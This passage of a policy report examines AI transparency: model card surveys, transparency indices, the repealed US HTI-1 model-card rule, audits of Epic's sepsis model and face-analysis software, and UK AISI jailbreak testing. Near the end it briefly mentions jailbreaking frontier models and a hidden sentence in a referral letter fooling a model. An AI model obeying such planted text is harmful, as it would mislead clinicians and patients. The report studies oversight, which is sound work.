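The usual compromise is confidential access, in which the auditor works inside the vendor's secure system and takes away only totals, such as error rates by group. Under the AI Act, notified bodies can examine training and test data where relevant, including through a remote connection. It is unclear whether they count as one of the "other parties" that Article 4a bars from seeing sensitive data. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft EU procedure would similarly give companies access to the AI Office's files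 only through outside advisers.

An auditor with confidential access still needs to know that the vendor is showing the data the model was trained on. The vendor could give the regulator a hash of the dataset on the day of training, which would expose a later substitution without revealing the records. The vendor would have to hash any sensitive data used for bias checks separately, because it must eventually delete that data. Patients would still have to trust the auditor's result.

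## Are model cards complete, accurate and used?

Most public model cards leave out the model's limitations, and usually nobody outside the developer checks what they contain. Finding out whether cards change anyone's decisions is harder, because researchers have to study the readers as well as the documents.

Much of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where companies, researchers and hobbyists share AI models. Developers there write cards voluntarily, and many of the models are experiments that will never be used in a hospital or a benefits office. A medical-device company may therefore well write better cards than these figures suggest.

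### What developers leave out

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) surveyed the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 43 percent, had a card, but these accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
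|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were far more likely to explain how they had built a model than how well it worked or where it failed. When they reported test results, they tended to give one average for the whole test set, although the original model card proposal recommended reporting results by group.

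Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) updated part of this survey in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, using 461,181 cards from July 2024. They found a section on risks, limits or misuse in 14 percent of the cards, down from 17 percent in 2022. About 85 percent of these sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the default template's prompts unanswered. Only 9,668 cards (2 percent) described any risk, compared with at least 13 percent in 2022. The number of cards that described a risk had roughly doubled, but the total had grown fourteenfold.

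Developers who did describe risks wrote mostly about bias and technical failure. Privacy and security, the category that includes attacks on a model, made up about 3 percent of the risks they mentioned. Puhlfürß and colleagues found a similar gap in a much smaller sample of ten cards. None of the ten explained the defences against outside threats, although 16 of 26 ethics guidelines recommended doing so. They picked five of the ten from cards that earlier studies had praised.

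*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) is the most recent of the large surveys and covers 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It used a tool from OWASP, a software-security organisation, to convert each model's public information into an AI bill of materials. The tool found stated limitations for 16.7 percent of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8 percent. Nearly every model had something in the description field, but only 211 had a meaningful description. The tool may have missed some information, since it found nothing in certain fields for any model, but its figure for limitations is close to the 2022 figure.

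Surveys like these depend on software because nobody can read half a million cards, but the cards are hard for software to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in documentation that included 100 Hugging Face cards. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names. About 65 percent of the 100 cards mentioned safety evaluation, though often only superficially. That share is much higher than in the large surveys. A law that only standardized section names would still make cards easier to compare.

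### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The large AI companies publish much longer documents than most developers on Hugging Face. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, scores how much these companies disclose about their main models.

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and test results, and 36 cover how people use it and what happens after release. The team asks each company for a report, or gathers public information if the company declines, and discusses the scores with the company before publishing them.

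| Edition | Companies scored | Mean score | Highest score | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, and the team's own research on six |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM a score of 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. It found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

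The fall from 58 to 41 overstates how much disclosure declined. Stanford CRFM changed the indicators in 2025, made several stricter, and scored four companies for the first time. Companies that write their own reports also tend to score higher, and fewer did so. According to CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent in 2024. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used for its model, but in 2025 it did not.

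Scores also depend heavily on what the checklist covers. xAI scored about 80 percent on Mamirov and colleagues' checklist in the same month that it scored 14 on the index. Safety tests and critical risks account for 45 percent of the marks on their checklist, while a third of the index's points concern what went into the model. Even on their checklist, jailbreaks, adversarial robustness and red-teaming results are together worth only 7 marks out of 100, so a company could publish nothing about resistance to attack and still score 93.

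These scores measure disclosure rather than safety, so a company gets the point for disclosing a risk evaluation whether its model did well or badly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a format for reporting AI tests, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as evidence that their testing was rigorous. A hospital that required vendors to score at least 80 on such a checklist would get longer documents but might not get better risk scores.

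### Who checks the claims?

Liang and colleagues point out that, unlike scientific papers, cards go through no equivalent of peer review. To check a card, a reader has to repeat the developer's tests, which usually requires the test data, code and exact prompts. Wan and colleagues found that the large companies often gave too little detail for this, and that only some let outsiders evaluate a model before release.

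They also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data. Overlap inflates a model's score, and an outsider who reran the test would get the same inflated result.

A model can perform much worse in hospitals than its developer reports. The developer of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals about patients who may be developing sepsis, reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but an independent evaluation found 0.63. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Lohachab, Jung and colleagues (2026) cite these results in *SMART*, their proposal for a clinical model card.

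The developer's figures may still have been accurate, because a model can do worse in a hospital with different patients or record-keeping. But a buyer who relied on those figures could have expected far better warnings than the hospital would get. A card that named the hospitals the figures came from would have been more useful than one that gave only the range.

Cards also become inaccurate when developers copy them. Rao and colleagues found that 96 percent of the risk sections they collected were exact duplicates of others, and they suspect that developers who adapt an existing model often reuse its risk section. The copied text may have been true of the original, but further training can add new weaknesses or remove the model's refusals, so a clinic that downloads the adapted version may not learn about these risks from its card.

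Model cards can also be published too late or become outdated. The transparency index gives credit for a risk evaluation only if the developer carried it out before release and disclosed it at release. A card published a month later may be accurate, but it comes too late for a hospital that installed the model in the first week. Mamirov and colleagues write that developers rarely revise the documentation after major updates, so a hospital can't assume that last year's card describes the version it is running.

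### Cards written by language models

Developers could fill many of the gaps by having a language model write the card. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) present a program that drafts a card from a model's files and any research paper about it. They tested it on 48 popular models that already had detailed cards written by people.

Of the 48 generated cards, 26 (54 percent) were entirely correct. The rest typically had one inaccurate section or subsection. Most errors were either speculation or statements that the cited source didn't support.

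The generated cards also scored about 0.9 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals, although nearly half contained an error. Similarity is a poor measure of accuracy because a small change in wording can make a true statement false. For example, "tested on children" and "not tested on children" differ by one word, but confusing them could injure someone. Similarity was lower in sections that required judgement, such as caveats and recommendations, which hospitals need most.

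Toma and colleagues used a better method to test a second program, which only rearranges existing cards into a standard order. They broke each original card into short factual statements, typically about 69 per card, and corrected this list by hand. They checked which statements were missing from the new version and which had no basis in the old one. A typical rearranged card was missing 4.5 percent of the original's statements. This method takes more work than computing a similarity score, but it shows a reviewer exactly which statements are missing or unsupported.

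*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger benchmark of 2,541 models and datasets. Its reference cards combine information from a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page, while the language models being tested are given only the paper. Completeness is the share of the reference card's fields that the generated card also fills in. A generated card that fills in 18 of the reference card's 20 fields is 90 percent complete, even if five of the entries are false.

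Zhang and colleagues also had three language models rate the generated cards from 1 to 5. They found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source, so a developer who picks the program that leaves the fewest blanks may get more unsupported claims. The ratings are uncertain. When two people rated the same set of reference cards, one gave an average of 4.5 and the other 3.7.

All these methods compare a card with other documents, so they can't detect an error in the developer's paper. If the paper overstates how well a risk score works, a faithful card will repeat the overstatement. The paper was also the most important input for Toma and colleagues' program, and many of the worst-documented models probably have no paper. Language models can make cards cheaper to produce and more uniform, but someone still has to test the risk score on patients.

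### Do readers choose better?

An experiment on readers should measure whether they choose a better model, notice its risks, and trust its output only as much as they should. Yoo and colleagues studied labels for two heart-related tools. Their study is useful for designers but could not measure any of these outcomes, because it collected opinions from 18 patients about hypothetical tools and had no comparison group. The patients wanted signs of outside approval, and they wanted the labels to be part of their existing care.

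A label that satisfies those reasonable preferences could still mislead. The summary screen for one tool showed an accuracy figure, a clinician's recommendation and a notice of FDA clearance, but clearance is often based only on equivalence to an older device. Yoo and colleagues define trust as willingness to adopt a tool and keep using it, so a label that led patients to rely on a bad tool would count as increasing trust.

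They also describe an earlier study in which Crisan and colleagues gave interactive cards to analysts with no AI expertise. The analysts' feedback suggested that designers have to consider the reader's organisation as well as the text. For instance, a nurse who spots a warning on a card can do little about it if only the IT department can switch the tool off.

A more informative experiment could ask 200 hospital buyers to choose between two risk scores, one of which misses many older patients. Half the buyers would get full model cards, and half would get only the vendors' brochures. The researchers would count how many chose the better score and how many noticed the other's flaw. A good card should lower trust in the bad score, so a study that treats any rise in trust as a success could reach the wrong conclusion.

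### The download experiment

Liang and colleagues tested whether better model cards affect downloads. They chose 42 popular models with no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. They then compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

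Researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart in November 2022. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2 percent, about the same as the 2.4 percent in the comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 10.6 to 47.5 percent), while the comparison group showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after both batches, and a holiday should also have reduced downloads in the comparison group. The difference between the batches may be due to chance, since both were small. The experiment is weak evidence that a detailed card makes a model more popular.

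Even a large and consistent rise in downloads would be weak evidence about safety. A download count doesn't show whether anyone read the card, what they used the model for, or whether they chose it over a better one. A program that downloads a model every night can add more to the count than a hospital that downloads it once and uses it on thousands of patients. A card may also attract users mainly because it has installation instructions.

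Fewer downloads may sometimes be the safest outcome. If a card shows that a skin-cancer classifier works badly on dark skin, some clinics should not use the classifier. That card would count as a failure in this experiment, which measured success by downloads.

### One document, several readers

A card for the hospital risk score would have at least five kinds of reader, who need different things from it.

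| Reader | Main question | What a card can provide | What the reader also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Can I rely on this score for this patient? | The intended patients and known failures | A warning on screen when the score doesn't suit the patient |
| Buyer | Will it work in our hospital? | Results by patient group, and where the data came from | A trial on the hospital's own records |
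| Auditor | Are the vendor's claims true? | A list of claims to check | The model, test data and code |
| Regulator | Does the product comply with the law? | A summary to start from | The full technical documentation, and power to demand more tests |
| Patient | Did this affect my care, and can I challenge it? | A plain account of the purpose and limits | Notice that the hospital used it, and a person to appeal to |

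The buyer probably benefits most from a model card, because a buyer can still choose a different product. A clinician usually has to work with whatever the hospital bought and has little time to read about it. A patient may never learn that the score exists. A longer card would help the auditor somewhat, but it would be harder for the clinician and the patient to use.

A vendor could keep one set of verified facts and produce a different document for each type of reader. The clinician's version might have three lines and the auditor's 30 pages, but both would give the same error rate for patients over 80. This would work only if the vendor updated every version together.

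### SMART, a template for clinical AI

Lohachab and colleagues designed SMART, a structured card for clinical AI, partly to make such facts easier to check. Its seven sections cover topics such as the intended patients, when clinicians should not use the model, and plans for monitoring it. The card describes the patients in the training data with standard medical codes. A hospital whose records use the same codes could count how many of its patients fit that description before buying the model.

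SMART also lists the performance a developer claims separately from the performance found in evaluation. In the sample card, for a model that predicts flare-ups of a chronic lung disease, the developer claims a score of 0.78 on the same measure as in the sepsis example. The space for evaluated results is marked "pending", so a buyer can see that nobody has confirmed the figure, which would not be obvious on an ordinary card.

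Each card goes from a developer to a reviewer and then to a publisher, and the system records every step on a blockchain, a shared log that no single participant can rewrite. It also stores a hash of the card there, so a hospital can tell whether the vendor has changed the card since publication.

To evaluate SMART, Lohachab and colleagues filled in sample cards with illustrative values, ran 748 successful transactions on a test network, and tried to tamper with the records. In one set of tests, they simulated five attacks by a privileged operator. The system blocked four, and the fifth succeeded but left a public trace. The evaluation shows that SMART can protect a card's history, but no clinicians used the cards to make a decision, so it doesn't show that SMART leads to safer care.

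The log can't show that a card was accurate when it was written. An entry in the "evaluated" column is only as reliable as the person who typed it, because SMART does not yet require independent confirmation of each result. The "validated" status that a card must reach before publication could also confuse readers, because it means only that a reviewer approved the document. The lung-disease card, for example, was published with its performance results still pending.

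### From voluntary to mandatory cards

The unanswered templates on Hugging Face are a warning for regulators, because developers can easily satisfy a rule that requires only a "limitations" section with a sentence that would suit any model, such as "the model may make mistakes". Regulators would learn more by asking questions whose answers can be wrong. For the hospital score, they might ask how many patients in the test were over 80, what share of seriously ill patients the score missed, and when the last attack test took place.

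Software can fill in some parts of a model card. Liang and colleagues found that tools for building models had apparently generated 85 percent of the environmental-impact sections. Tools could also record a model's version, training date and test results, which would leave developers more time for the parts that need judgement.

Many companies also don't publish some information until someone asks for it. In reports requested for the 2024 transparency index, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators. Participation was much lower a year later, which shows how easily voluntary disclosure can stop. A legal duty would make stopping harder, but it might also lead companies to disclose only the minimum.

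Developers who publish model cards voluntarily are an unreliable guide to how other companies would behave under a mandate. Those who choose to write detailed cards may already test their models more carefully, so a good card may indicate a good model without having made it better. A company that is required to write a card may give the job to its lawyers, who have reason to keep any admission of weakness vague. The US rule that required developers of certified hospital software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool is a closer test of a mandate's effects than the voluntary model cards on Hugging Face.

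## Why did the United States drop model cards for hospital prediction tools?

From January 2025, the US government required companies that sell certified health-record software to provide a model card disclosing 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied with it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, created the requirement under President Biden and repealed it under President Trump, and it ends on 28 December 2026. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that the requirement was very burdensome and that other rules cover safety.

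### The HTI-1 rule

ONC certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC can therefore affect almost every American hospital by changing the conditions of certification.

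ONC's January 2024 rule, "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability" (HTI-1), gave developers until the end of that year to add model cards for predictive tools such as sepsis alerts and readmission scores. ONC had first proposed to cover every predictive tool that certified software "enables or interfaces with". After objections, it limited the requirement to tools that the developer supplies as part of its certified product, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A risk score from a hospital's record vendor therefore needed a card, but the same score built by the hospital's own analysts and run in the same software did not.

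HTI-1 also required developers to analyse and reduce each tool's risks in eight areas, including robustness, fairness and security, and to publish a summary of how they did so. The rule did not prescribe an adversarial-robustness test, and none of the 31 source attributes covered how a tool performs under attack.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, sold hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent evaluation published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. It scored 0.63, well below Epic's own figures.

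The results look worse as a count of patients. The model flagged 18 percent of stays (6,971), but only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. It missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). The main purpose of an alert is to find patients whom clinicians have overlooked, but the model found only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

No federal rule required a model card when Wong and colleagues ran their test. If HTI-1 had applied, a hospital considering the model could have looked for the following:

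| Group of source attributes | Number | What the hospital could have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | Who built the model, who paid for it and what its score means |
| Purpose | 4 | Which patients and staff it was for, and what part it should play in decisions |
| Unsuitable uses and known risks | 2 | Where Epic advised against using it |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | Which patients Epic left out, and whether the model used race, sex or age |
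| Fairness in development | 2 | What Epic had done to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Whether anyone had tested the model on other hospitals' data, and who |
| Measured performance | 5 | Epic's own figures, and outside ones if there were any |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often someone would check accuracy and fairness, including on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often Epic would revise the model and correct problems |

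The entries on external validation would probably have been the most useful. HTI-1 did not require external validation, and a developer without outside results could mark those entries as unavailable. But a purchasing committee that saw the gap would have had good reason to test the model on its own records before relying on Epic's figures.

Even an accurate card could not have given the hospital its own false-alarm rate, which depends on how common sepsis is there. About 7 percent of the Michigan stays involved sepsis. Suppose the rate at another hospital is 3 percent, and the model misses the same share of sepsis cases and wrongly flags the same share of other patients. In 1,000 stays, it would correctly flag about 10 patients and wrongly flag about 165, so only one flag in 18 would be right. The hospital could calculate this from a card that gives both error rates, but not from the single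 score that Epic reported.

A model also looks more accurate if the test includes predictions made after doctors had started treatment, which are useless as warnings. HTI-1 required developers to report the model's validity but did not specify how to measure it.

The news site STAT reported that Epic overhauled the model in 2022 after criticism of its false alarms. That was more than two years before the first cards were due, so outside testing and publicity can lead to repairs without a mandate. But few hospital tools get as much attention from researchers or journalists as Epic's model did.

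A card might have exposed a different failure more directly. Commenting on the repeal, the California Department of Justice (2026) cited a 2019 study in *Science* of a tool that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The tool underestimated how ill Black patients were because it treated past healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. If a card had stated that the tool predicted costs, a reader might have spotted the problem without testing it.

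California also described a model at the University of California San Francisco that predicted which patients would miss appointments. Staff double-booked those patients' appointments, which more often affected poor and marginalised patients. A card could have described the model accurately and still not prevented the harm, because much of it came from how the hospital used the predictions.

### ONC's reasons for repeal

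ONC proposed to drop the cards in December 2025, in a rule called HTI-5. Healthcare Dive (2025) reported it as one of two proposals to undo Biden-era policies on health technology. As California's letter recounts, ONC gave four reasons:

1. Most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards.
2. No published research showed that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI.
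3. Technology companies outside the certification programme sold similar tools without having to supply cards.
4. Removing the burden would encourage innovation.

The third reason has some merit, since HTI-1 imposed costs on some companies but not on their competitors. But that is as much a reason to extend the requirement to the competitors as to repeal it. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, added that certified developers benefit in return, because certification makes hospitals more likely to trust and adopt their products.

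ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026) presents the changes as a way to reduce burden and refocus certification on the standard interfaces through which health software exchanges data. The final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven, whereas ONC had originally proposed removing 34, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

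ONC dropped both the model cards and the risk-management duty. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of commenters opposed removing the cards. According to the post, ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but concluded that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health record software, welcomed several of the final rule's changes but did not mention model cards.

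### Were the cards rarely opened?

In its proposal, ONC wrote that it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. A lack of public evidence is much weaker than evidence that nobody had. Medical record software can log which screens users open, but vendors and hospitals hold those logs and seldom publish them. The cards had also existed for less than a year, which is too short for most researchers to study a new requirement and publish the results.

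The American Medical Informatics Association, a professional body for specialists in health data, made a similar objection. It asked what literature review or monitoring ONC had used, because without that information nobody could tell whether the cards had failed or ONC had simply not measured their effects (AMIA, 2026).

Still, ONC is probably right about clinicians. AMIA conceded that physicians may not always look at the information, but its physician members said they would distrust a tool if they could not find out how its developer had trained it.

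But AMIA argued that the cards were mainly for the committees that evaluate AI for a whole health system, and other commenters made the same point about purchasing and safety teams. The number of times a card is opened is a poor measure of its value to these readers. If six committee members each read a card once and the hospital then used the tool on 50,000 patients a year, the log would show six openings and 50,000 predictions. The card would look almost unused even if the committee had restricted the tool to adults because of it. ONC would have learned more by asking how many purchasing decisions involved a card and how often the card changed the decision.

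HTI-1 was partly responsible for this confusion. It required developers to show the cards to users inside the record software, which is convenient for clinicians whose hospital already has the tool, but a hospital still comparing vendors might not have access to that screen. AMIA suggested central or public repositories where buyers could compare cards. ONC could have moved the cards to a public website and stopped requiring developers to display them to clinicians. That would have addressed ONC's main objection and kept the information available.

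### Did anyone benefit?

The commenters had little direct evidence that the cards worked. What they mostly had was evidence that people wanted the information.

In August 2022, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened an inquiry into healthcare algorithms. Many hospitals told the office that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased, and had little insight into how the vendors had built them. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. These findings show why a hospital might need a model card, but not whether the cards that arrived in 2025 met that need.

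California also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90 percent of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important, but the coalition promotes its own model card, so its members were likely to be sympathetic. In an American Medical Association survey that AMIA cited, 78 percent of physicians said information on how an AI tool's performance is monitored would be useful, and 72 percent said the same of performance and validation data. However, it is easy to call information useful, and many people who want a warning label never read it.

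AMIA acknowledged that there was too little evidence to determine how well the cards promoted safe use, and it called the repeal premature for that reason. ONC and AMIA therefore agreed that nobody had demonstrated a benefit. But ONC thought a burdensome rule should go unless someone could show that it worked, while AMIA wanted to keep a new safety rule until it had been fairly tested.

AMIA's position is stronger here because developers had already built the screens and written the first cards, so repeal saves only the cost of maintaining them. Its argument would be weaker if maintenance cost nearly as much as the initial work, but neither AMIA's comments nor the parts of ONC's proposal that California quotes give a figure.

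### Hospitals' own checks

Local testing can show a hospital whether a tool works on its patients, which no model card can. A January 2025 *Health Affairs* paper by Paige Nong and colleagues examined how common such testing was before the mandate, using a 2023 survey of US hospitals. About 65 percent of the hospitals used predictive models, and 79 percent of those had models from the developer of their records software, the kind of tool HTI-1 later covered.

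Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61 percent said they had checked them for accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent said they had checked them for bias. These figures are self-reported, and a hospital could say yes after briefly checking one model, so the share that carefully tested every model is likely lower.

Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models. The others depended most on what vendors told them, and they will probably lose the most from the repeal. A large health system can employ statisticians and demand documents from its suppliers, but a small rural hospital may have one person in charge of all its software. That person might have had no prompt to ask questions other than a card showing that nobody outside the vendor had tested the model.

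Model cards could also have made local testing easier. An analyst who knows which patients the developer excluded and how it defined sepsis can repeat the developer's test on the hospital's own records and compare the results. Without those details, the analyst can't tell whether a difference comes from the patients, the definition or the model.

### Do other rules cover the gap?

Much of the decision-support software inside health records falls outside the FDA's device rules, so ONC's argument that other regulators are responsible for safety does not hold for many tools. AMIA noted that FDA guidance from 2026 narrows the agency's oversight further.

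The nondiscrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals and other healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. The model card was an obvious place to check. As California pointed out, the repeal makes the remaining rule harder to obey, because hospitals lose their right to see a standard list of inputs.

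The nondiscrimination rule also doesn't address plain inaccuracy. A sepsis model that missed 67 percent of cases regardless of patients' race, sex or age would be a bad model, but it would not necessarily discriminate against anyone. If it were exempt from FDA review, no federal rule would require its developer to disclose how often it fails.

A hospital can still ask for the 31 source attributes in its purchasing contract, and *Nonalgorithmic* recommends asking again whenever the vendor updates the model. Many large health systems may get model cards this way. AMIA reported that health systems already request them from current and prospective vendors, which suggests that some developers would supply them without a mandate. But each hospital would have to negotiate separately, and one with little bargaining power might get only marketing material. AMIA also warned that developers could start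 charging extra for features that certification no longer requires.

### The $1.55 billion saving

The health department's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers all of HTI-5, not just the model cards. According to Pennic, it represents savings of $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7 percent a year so that later savings count for less. Dividing $108.1 million by 0.07 gives about $1.54 billion.

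The figure combines the savings from removing 14 certification criteria and revising seven others, many of which have nothing to do with AI, so the cards might account for a large or small part of it. The estimate also does not show how much hospitals will spend getting the same facts from each vendor, a cost that California accused ONC of ignoring.

### What two years of cards can show

The mandate showed that a government can require model cards for software that nearly every hospital uses. It produced almost no evidence on whether the cards were accurate, whether purchasing teams read them, or whether they made any patient safer.

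The main reason is that nobody planned a comparison group. ONC applied the model card requirement to all certified developers on the same date. If hospitals tested their tools more often in 2026 than in 2023, the cards might be the cause, but hospitals were also adopting more AI and had their own reasons to check it more carefully.

ONC could have phased in the requirement. For example, it could have required cards for a random half of the covered tools in January 2025 and for the rest in January 2026. Researchers could then have compared how many hospitals tested, restricted or rejected the tools in each half during that year. They would not have needed to count deaths, which depend on so many other things that a small effect would be hard to detect.

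The exempt tools could have served as a rougher comparison group. Suppose the share of tools that hospitals checked for bias rose from 44 to 60 percent among those with mandatory cards, and from 44 to 54 percent among exempt tools. The cards might then account for the extra 6 percentage points. But hospitals that build their own tools were already more likely to test them in 2023, so they may differ from other hospitals in ways that would distort the result.

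The repeal gives researchers a second chance to study the question. Some developers will probably stop maintaining their cards after 28 December, while others will continue because their customers insist. A researcher could compare the two groups by surveying hospitals now and in a year, although developers that keep their cards may also be more careful in other ways. ONC's claim about clinicians would be easier to check, because vendors could count how often users opened the cards in 2025 and 2026 and publish the totals without revealing patient information.

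## Does testing change how deployed systems behave?

To find out whether testing changes how a system behaves, researchers have to measure the system itself, whereas surveys of hospitals can show whether model cards changed what buyers did. Ideally, researchers would measure the same product in real use before and after the test and compare it with similar untested products over the same period.

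No one appears to have published a study of whether a mandatory adversarial-robustness test changes how deployed systems behave. New York City's mandatory bias audits did not include measurements from before the law. Veterans Affairs withdrew four AI uses under M-25-21, but the public forms for them did not record how well they worked. The closest studies examine tests that no law required.

### A public audit of face analysis

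In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, a study of commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They named three companies: IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++. All three companies' products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They tested the online services that other firms pay to build into their own apps, so they measured what customers received.

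| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 points |
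| Kairos | No | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 points |

All three named companies released new versions within about six months of receiving the results privately in December 2017. IBM took 66 days. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men were already low and barely changed.

The main weakness of this comparison is that nobody measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. But to match even IBM's improvement, the smallest of the three, Amazon would have needed a gap of about 49 points in 2017 and Kairos one of about 40. The largest gap anyone measured that year was 34 points. The audit therefore probably caused much of the improvement, although five companies are a small sample and the researchers did not choose Amazon and Kairos at random.

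The companies might also have tuned their products to the test. The researchers had not given them the photographs, but the original paper explained how to assemble a similar set, and IBM did so. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent on darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent. The figures differed because IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 percent. A customer who accepted every answer would have seen an error rate closer to 17 percent.

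Making software better at identifying a person's sex also doesn't guarantee that it will perform better on other tasks. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms, covering most of the industry, on whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A police force would therefore have been wrong to assume that repairs to sex-classification software had made face-matching software reliable.

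Gender Shades was a voluntary audit by outsiders, and the *New York Times* ran an article about it. The companies had to worry about their reputations, and a firm that did nothing would look worse once its rivals had fixed their products. Under the EU's AI Act, most of the required test results will go into a technical file that the public can't read. A regulator can press a company to act on those results, but newspapers and competitors can't, so a mandate that keeps results private may not have the same effect as Gender Shades.

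### Britain's tests of safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023, partly by trying to jailbreak them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier.

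That change is large and matters to attackers, but it applies only to certain kinds of malicious request. AISI also found that safeguards varied between models and that every system it tested had weaknesses. So a hospital can't infer from this result that a new model is 40 times harder to fool with a sentence hidden in a referral letter.

It is also hard to say how much AISI's testing contributed. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that AISI's findings help developers strengthen their safeguards. This is plausible, since an engineer who receives a working jailbreak can start on a fix the same day. But the developers were also doing their own research and had commercial reasons to avoid a scandal. The comparison is between two different models, and it includes no third model that AISI didn't test. AISI's experts presumably also got better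 at jailbreaking, which would make the newer model's improvement look smaller than it was.

AISI works with developers by agreement. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". Its results are therefore evidence about companies that cooperate with testers. A company that let testers in only because it had to might be slower to fix what they found.

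AISI could measure its own effect with fairly little effort. If it found ten comparable weaknesses in a model, it could report a random five immediately and the other five a month later. At the end of that month, before reporting the second five, it would check how many of each five the developer had fixed. Fixes in the unreported group would show what the developer would have done without AISI's report. AISI would have to leave out any weakness too dangerous to withhold for a month, so it would probably learn little about the worst ones.

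### How a system can pass and still fail in use

Even a thorough test may not show how a deployed system behaves, because the system may have changed since the test. A vendor might test its risk score in March and retrain it in April, or a developer might change a model's safeguards between the last test and the release. The setting can also differ from the one tested. Epic's sepsis alerts, for example, worked much less well in some hospitals than the company's figures suggested. A regulator can address both problems by asking vendors to retest the system after each significant change and to do so where people will use it.

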